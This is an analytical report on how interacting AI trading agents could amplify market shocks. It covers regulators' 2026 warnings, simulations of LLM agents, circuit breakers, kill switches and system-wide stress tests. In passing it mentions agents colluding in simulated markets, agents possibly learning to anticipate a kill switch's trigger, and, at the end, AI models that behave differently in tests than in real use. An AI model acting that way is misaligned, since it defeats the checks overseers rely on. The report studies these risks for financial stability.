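AI can also make firms behave alike even when it places no orders. In one of the FMSB's illustrative cases, a language model turns news and analysts' reports into a signal for a currency-trading system. If many firms used similar models to process the same news, their systems could all favor the same trades, and a person approving each trade might not notice the pattern.

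Another case imagines two firms whose learning agents trade the same corporate bonds. If both respond to the same signal by withdrawing their offers, prices could jump. One agent might also mistake the effect of its own trades for news and trade more, which is a feedback loop with a single member. The FMSB considers these familiar risks that firms' existing testing and monitoring can address. This seems right for the second risk, which a firm could find by simulating how its own trades move prices. It is less convincing for the first, because neither firm can test the other's agent. (The saloon cars on cruise control also looked harmless until seven of them drove in a line.)

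The FMSB sees no clear need for separate AI rules at present, but its members would bear the cost of new rules. That is a reason for caution about its view of the risks, though its account of current practice agrees with the Bank's survey.

### Shared suppliers

The surveys give better evidence of exposure to common-mode failure. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

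The Cambridge Centre found similar overlap worldwide. Among the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. The total exceeds 100% because many firms use several suppliers, which may help them if one supplier fails. A firm that can switch within minutes is much less exposed than one that has built its software around a single model, but the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

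These figures also do not show that the firms' agents would make the same decisions. Ross and colleagues compared seven models and found that sharing a supplier made no significant difference to how similarly they traded. Concentration among suppliers is therefore mainly evidence that one outage or faulty update could disable many firms at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

### What officials warned about in 2026

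In the speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned about risks in cyberattacks, trading and payments. The warnings rest on different amounts of evidence. The warning about cyberattacks, which Breeden called the most immediate concern, drew on tests of actual models by the UK's AI Security Institute. On payments, Breeden acknowledged that people still completed most transactions themselves, while companies were working to automate that step.

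Breeden warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, but the experiment on herding that the speech cited had only just begun. The speech relied on the FMSB's review for current use, so the two aren't independent evidence that autonomous AI is rare in trading. The main reason for concern was the speed of AI progress. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. But these gains don't show how widely agents are used, since a firm may hold back a capable agent for legal or commercial reasons.

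In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility on 16 November that customers' agents might notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs that a bank is in trouble, and move deposits automatically. EconoTimes summarises his argument in *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

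Suppose a bank can pay out 20% of its deposits before it has to sell assets at a loss. It has ten days to find help if customers withdraw 2% of deposits a day, but only ten hours if their agents withdraw 2% an hour. Agents could also make the run larger, because many people never react to a small difference in interest rates or a worrying news story, while an agent might react every time.

Barr reported that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and could not verify that the customers had authorised them. This shows that agents have begun to reach retail accounts, but not how many there are or whether they would leave a bank at the same time. Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

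Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. They pointed to cyberattacks, complicated loans for AI projects and the chance that disappointing profits would bring down share prices. The 87% doesn't measure concern about agents reacting to one another, since a fall in AI shares could set off forced selling without any AI agent taking part. In the earlier Cambridge survey, more regulators saw AI as a help to financial stability (22%) than as a challenge to it (13%), which suggests that the wording and timing of the question matter a great deal.

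The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, went further than Breeden had in June. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. It also warned that shared technologies and suppliers were linking financial firms more closely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee considered what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

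Incidents in which agents did something unintended are good evidence that firms can lose control of them, but weaker evidence about markets, where the damage also depends on how much the agents trade and how others respond. The amplification that the Bank did identify in markets that autumn came from a more familiar source, hedge funds that had borrowed heavily and were cutting their positions. The Bank's market contacts suggested that this had contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited.

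On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Such advice can make individual firms safer, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to fail together.

### Did the regulators wait too long?

Early in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused British financial regulators of taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. The Bank of England denied this, and on 1 April sent the committee a letter describing its work on AI.

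The record supports the Bank on cyberattacks and, to some extent, the committee on trading. The Bank and the FCA have surveyed firms' use of AI since 2019, and in May 2026 they and the Treasury set out practical steps against AI-assisted attacks. On trading agents, Breeden described experiments and open questions, including whether markets need new ways to halt faulty AI. She also conceded that existing rules were not written for autonomous agents and that having a person approve every action is probably unrealistic.

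Studying AI before regulating it is reasonable when perhaps 2% of firms give it much autonomy and the general rules on automated trading already apply to it. But the argument for waiting depends on regulators noticing when that share rises. The Bank's survey records what firms choose to report at one point in time, and agents could spread widely before the next one.

### Project Logos

The experiment that Breeden mentioned is *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts LLM agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. According to the BIS's poster, the researchers want to find out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify price movements under stress, and what might change their behaviour.

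The BIS described the project as ongoing in June 2026, and the project page still listed no results at the end of August. The BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report.

The comparison with rule-based managers should help show which effects come from using LLMs, but it can't by itself separate shared reactions from feedback. The researchers could do that by running the same agents twice, once in a market where their trades move prices and once with a price path fixed in advance. Any extra selling in the first run would come from feedback.

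### Lists of risks, and what each risk rests on

Several research groups have tried to list the ways interacting agents can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by the agents' aims. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The report also names seven factors that make these failures more likely, including network effects and destabilising dynamics.

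*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, covers a narrower case, in which an organisation controls how its agents are set up. Its six types of failure include errors that pass from agent to agent and "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail in the same way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, relies more on imagined cases, including a power grid run by interacting agents. The FMSB has its own list for trading.

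The lists use different names for some of the same risks, and the evidence behind the risks varies widely:

| Risk | Name in the lists | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' reactions feed on one another | Destabilising dynamics (Hammond) | Observed among simpler programs, as in the flash crash |
| Similar agents fail alike | Monoculture collapse (Gradient), model commonality (FMSB) | Observed in ordinary software; experiments with LLMs |
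| An error passes from agent to agent | Cascading reliability failures (Gradient) | Experiments, mostly with planted errors |
| Agents cooperate against others without an agreement | Collusion (Hammond), model coordination (FMSB) | Experiments in simulated markets |
| A group develops goals or abilities that its members lack | Emergent agency (Hammond) | Mostly scenarios |

The faster bank runs that Barr described are also a scenario, although the fund experiments give some support to the idea that agents may withdraw from a sound institution.

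Someone designing a test can use the lists to decide what to look for, but the lists give little indication of which risk deserves the most money or attention. A risk that appears on several lists isn't necessarily more likely, since researchers in a small field read the same papers and cite the same accidents.

### A more useful question for firms

Surveys could come closer to measuring the danger if regulators asked firms how much their trading agents would sell when prices fall, as well as whether they use such agents. Garcia Seuma's estimate for Hyperliquid started from the sales forced by each 1% fall in price. Regulators could get the same figure from every large firm by having it run its agents on recorded data and report how much they would sell after a fall of 1%, 5% or 10%.

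Suppose the answers for some market added up to £200 million of sales after a 1% fall, and each £100 million of sales lowered the price by 0.1%. These sales would lower the price by a further 0.2%, a loop gain of 0.2. If the agents' holdings grew fivefold while the number of firms using agents and everything else stayed the same, the gain would reach 1. The price impact would still be open to dispute, as it is for the crash of 1987.

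## Tests of safeguards: what weakens an internal feedback loop

Firms usually prepare for outside shocks with a buffer, spare parts or a limit on their own losses. All three can fail against a feedback loop. A firm with a buffer of 10 survives an outside shock that costs it 8. But if the firm and its competitors react to the shock with a loop gain of 0.8, its total loss is 8/(1 − 0.8), or 40, which is four times its buffer.

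Spare parts work best when parts fail independently. If two servers fail independently, each on one day in a hundred, both are down on one day in ten thousand. But if either server's failure overloads the other, both are down on about one day in fifty.

Limits on individual agents' losses can make a crash worse. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three LLMs how they would trade a holding of 300 shares in 108 market situations. They then built a simulated market whose agents buy and sell as often as those models did. In one test, each agent had a stop-loss, an automatic order to sell after a 3% loss. In 400 of the 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, because the first sales set off other agents' stop-losses. Making agents stop trading after a 3% loss, instead of selling, prevented most of this amplification.

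### Pausing the market

A trading halt pauses selling and gives buyers time to arrive. The five-second pause during the flash crash of 2010 came just before prices recovered. American stock exchanges have had rules for market-wide halts since 1988. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

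A halt also stops investors from selling what they own. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a halt. In the model, some investors sell early to avoid being stuck with shares during a halt. Their sales bring the price closer to the trigger, so a halt becomes more likely and more investors sell. The safeguard itself thus creates a positive feedback loop, which traders call the magnet effect.

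*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) describes how Chen and colleagues checked the model against trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the trigger, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the theory, but a market that has already fallen 5% is usually turbulent anyway, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of the turbulence came from fear of the halt.

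The best-known failure is China's stock market circuit breaker. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts thought the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

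The regulator said that the halt had done more harm than good but was not the main reason for the slump. BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reported that shares in Hong Kong also fell 7% in those days, which supports the view that the halt was not the main reason. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) also provides some evidence of hurried buying, from a few Chinese shares that rose to their daily price ceilings. On one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was about 3% from the market-wide trigger.

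The American halt had been used only once, in 1997, before the pandemic set it off four times in ten days:

| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped at | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's international body, found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed and that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Chen was less convinced that the halts were needed and told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the trigger.

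Both favourable studies come from organisations that run or represent exchanges, and neither could observe what would have happened on the same days without a halt. March 2020 was also a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so share traders had almost no time to rush to trade before the halt. E-mini futures had already fallen overnight to their own 5% limit before each of those three halts.

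The Chinese and American results are compatible if the harm depends on how the circuit breaker is designed. Investors have less reason to rush to sell when a halt lasts 15 minutes and follows an unusually large fall than when it may last all day and follows a fairly ordinary one. Chen recommends setting the trigger in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which is higher in China than in the United States. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price would weaken the magnet effect.

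### Halts and kill switches for AI traders

Breeden raised the possibility of similar halts, or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that a person could approve every action an agent takes, and arithmetic supports her. If 400 agents each make a decision every four minutes, they make 100 decisions a minute. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take 50 people. A shared approval queue could also back up just when most agents were submitting trades, as Waymo's queue backed up during the power cut.

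Wang and Saxena tested an exchange pause and a kill switch on their simulated agents. The pause followed the American rule for large individual shares, under which the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The researchers then showed a fake headline about an investigation into the company to the agents, who sold. The price crashed, but the pause didn't start in any of 300 runs. The sell orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price.

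The pause worked better against a large sale by an outside trader. That sale alone lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek's model, the price fell 17.3% without the pause and 12.9% with it, so the pause removed a little over half of the agents' contribution to the fall.

The kill switch worked much better. It froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually far within 60 seconds, without input from the language model. The average fall after the headline shrank from about 9.6% to 1.1%, and the agents no longer deepened the fall caused by the outside sale.

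The switch also triggered false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it froze the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the agents modelled on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. The Gemini agents often bought after a fall, so a freeze could also remove useful buyers.

These results probably overstate how well the kill switch would work in a real market. The simulated market always contains traders who know what the share is worth and buy when it is cheap. They keep buying while the agents are frozen, whereas real buyers may withdraw in a crash. The simulated agents also can't learn to anticipate a freeze. The AI speculators in Dou's experiments learned to trade on whether the price had crossed certain levels, so similar agents could learn a kill switch's trigger if it were fixed.

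### Lowering the gain

A trading halt does not weaken the reactions after trading resumes. Other safeguards reduce how much of a disturbance each member passes on, as the steady car did on the ring road and the message filter did between LLM agents.

In computing, the simplest such safeguard is a limit on retries. The service in the earlier example, which can handle 1,000 requests a second, got stuck at a demand of 800 because retries doubled the load. If senders may add retries equal to at most 10% of their original requests, the load can't exceed 880, and the service recovers by itself. But the limit also blocks needed retries during harmless faults. If a brief glitch makes a fifth of the requests fail, 160 a second need a retry and only 80 get one.

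Randomised waiting prevents retries from arriving together. If 1,000 programs lose their connection at the same moment and each tries again after exactly ten seconds, the service receives 1,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time between 0 and 20 seconds, the service receives about 50 a second. The average wait is the same, but some programs wait longer. The number of retries is also the same, so randomised waiting isn't enough when load stays above the service's capacity. Programs then also have to wait longer after each failure or give up.

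Load shedding means rejecting some work immediately so that the rest finishes in time. AWS engineers did something similar in October 2025, when they held back new work to relieve the overloaded lease manager. The harm falls on the people whose requests are rejected. A service that drops health checks along with customers' requests may also mark working machines as failed and remove them. Shedding load can also strengthen a different feedback loop. During the Iberian blackout, disconnecting customers tended to raise the voltage, and high voltage had been tripping the generators.

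Relaxing a rule that forces firms to sell is the financial equivalent of a retry limit. British life insurers had to pass a "resilience test", which required them to show they could still pay their debts if share prices fell by another 25%. Suppose an insurer has shares worth 100 and other assets worth 60, and owes 135. It barely passes, because a 25% fall would leave it with 135. If shares then fall by 10%, its assets are worth 150, and it can pass only by selling a third of its shares, which cuts its holding from 90 to 60. If many insurers do this at once, prices fall further and they all have to sell again. If the regulator reduces the test to a further fall of 15%, the insurer passes without selling anything.

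Danielsson and Shin report that the British authorities suspended the test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The authorities weakened it in 2002, when share prices were falling again, to prevent forced sales. Nobody can say how much selling this avoided. The policy also moves risk to the insurer's customers, since the insurer in the example could not pay them in full after a further fall of about 17%. If firms come to expect such relief, they may keep smaller safety margins in good times, which would make the next crisis worse.

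Larger buffers can also lower the gain, because a firm that can absorb the first loss doesn't have to sell. In 2022, a rise in British government bond (gilt) yields forced pension schemes and LDI funds, which use borrowed money to hedge pension promises, to sell about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks. Regulators then told LDI funds to hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. The Bank of England (2024) estimated that the same group would sell only about £1.5 billion in a simulated shock. Only part of this drop is due to the buffers, because the pension liabilities that LDI funds hedged had also fallen, from about £1.4 trillion to £600 billion.

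The simulation also showed that, as a side effect, the buffers moved some of the selling to the corporate bond market, which has fewer buyers. The funds used their buffers to absorb the first loss but wanted to refill them within days. They asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion, and many schemes raised the money by selling corporate bonds or taking money out of funds that held them.

### Making agents differ

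If near-identical agents strengthen a loop, making them different should weaken it. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses a simulation to test which differences matter. AI agents manage savings for many clients and own 5% of a market of 20 large American shares. Each agent gets its opinions about the shares from one of a few model providers. Half of the agents also have a rule to reduce all their shareholdings when volatility rises, and three in ten have one to halve them after a 15% loss.

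Kohli measured extreme forced selling by how far the agents pushed down the whole market over five days, using the fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. In the basic version, that fall was between about 1.4% and 2%.

| Change to the basic version | Effect on extreme forced selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one with 80% of clients | 0% |
| Advice that depends more on the individual client | +6% |
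| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on the agents' share of daily trading | −35% |
| Varied risk rules | −52% |
| Slower trades, trading limit and varied rules together | −63% |

The effects of the last three measures overlap, and varied rules provide most of the benefit. If the three worked independently, together they would cut the selling by 76%.

Using more providers made no difference because an agent that favours one company mostly buys its shares by selling others, which hardly affects the market as a whole. The risk rules, by contrast, reduce all holdings at once, and they respond to the same volatility whichever model the client uses.

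The best safeguard depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent reduced its holdings as volatility rose, varying the rules cut extreme selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19%. All the agents observe the same volatility, and slower trading doesn't change that signal much. When every agent sold after a loss, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34%, while varying the rules had no clear effect. The clients had different portfolios, so they already reached their loss limits at different times.

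Having several providers did help when one of them was wrong. A false signal that reached only one provider lowered the market by 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same signal reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference.

The finding about providers depends heavily on how Kohli built the agents, which follow equations. The choice of provider affects their opinions but never their risk rules. In Wang and Saxena's market, the language model itself decides whether to sell after a fall, and the choice of model matters there. Mixing three models reduced the fall after the large outside sale from 17.3% to 12.8%, because one of the three didn't sell in response to prices. Mixing didn't help against the fake headline, which made all three models sell. Using several models therefore helps only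 if they respond differently to the shock, and Ross and colleagues found that capable models tend to respond alike.

Adding variety can also add agents that amplify selling. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, the fake headline rarely crashed a market with 200 DeepSeek agents, though it still crashed one with 400. But one of the personalities, a trend follower, made agents sell when prices fell, even if they used the model that normally ignored prices. The outside sale then caused prices to fall 12.7% instead of 9.2%. In Kohli's simulation, adding strong random noise to each agent's opinions raised extreme selling by 12% and cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year, largely through unnecessary trading.

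Combining slower trades, varied rules and a trading limit had no measurable cost to clients in the simulation. It cut extreme selling by 59–70% in all 14 alternative versions that Kohli tried, including some with different assumptions about how far sales move prices. But every version represents other investors only by a formula for prices, so they cannot trade ahead of an agent that sells slowly over five days.

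On its own, the strictest version of the trading limit cut extreme selling by 59%, but it was in force on 54% of days. The limit also postpones sales, and a backlog can be dangerous, as the portfolio insurers' unfinished sales may have been in October 1987. In the simulation, the limit is a percentage of normal trading volume, which is fixed. Volume rises in a real panic, so a limit tied to current volume would let the agents sell more, as happened with the large seller's program in 2010.

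### Testing the whole system

A regulator that examines firms one at a time can't see how they would affect one another. The Bank of England tried to study these effects with its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it describes as the first exercise of its kind. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms took part. The Bank asked them how they would respond to a ten-day shock in which gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, corporate bonds lost value and a hedge fund defaulted.

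In the first of the exercise's two rounds, each firm reported what it would do. The Bank added up the answers, compared what firms expected of one another, and worked out the effect on markets. In the second round, it gave the firms a worse scenario that reflected their combined actions and asked whether they would change their plans. The Bank thus traced one cycle of the feedback loop by hand.

The most useful finding concerned repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo for cash in an emergency, but over a third of those would not have received it from any participating bank for at least one of their funds. The firms' plans looked reasonable individually but could not all work at once.

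Banks and hedge funds bought nearly all the gilts that others wanted to sell. In the corporate bond market, sellers quickly outnumbered buyers, and about £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled in the first round. Lower prices in the second round reduced this only to about £2 billion. Most sellers needed cash or wanted to reduce risk, so they kept selling, while potential buyers needed weeks or months to act.

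The firms' combined actions therefore amplified the shock, but the Bank found no evidence that the expected fall in corporate bond prices would cause significant further sales. Two rounds covering two weeks could miss a slower feedback loop. The firms also reported what they thought they would do, and they might act differently in a real panic.

The main drawback of such an exercise is how long it takes. The Bank launched this one in June 2023 and published the results in November 2024, using firms' positions from October 2023. By the time of publication, hedge funds had gone from net lenders in the gilt repo market to borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut this lending by 10% during a similar shock, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, more than doubling the sales in the exercise. Outdated results can therefore make the market look safer than it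 is. An exercise could also make firms behave more alike. If every fund learns that banks won't lend in a crisis and plans to sell bonds on the first day instead, the selling will come sooner.

A second exercise, on private markets, began in December 2025, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. Breeden wants AI to change how the Bank runs such simulations. If software agents make the decisions, firms could connect those agents to a simulated market and run hundreds of rounds instead of asking managers what they would do. The results would still be uncertain because, as Breeden noted, some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.
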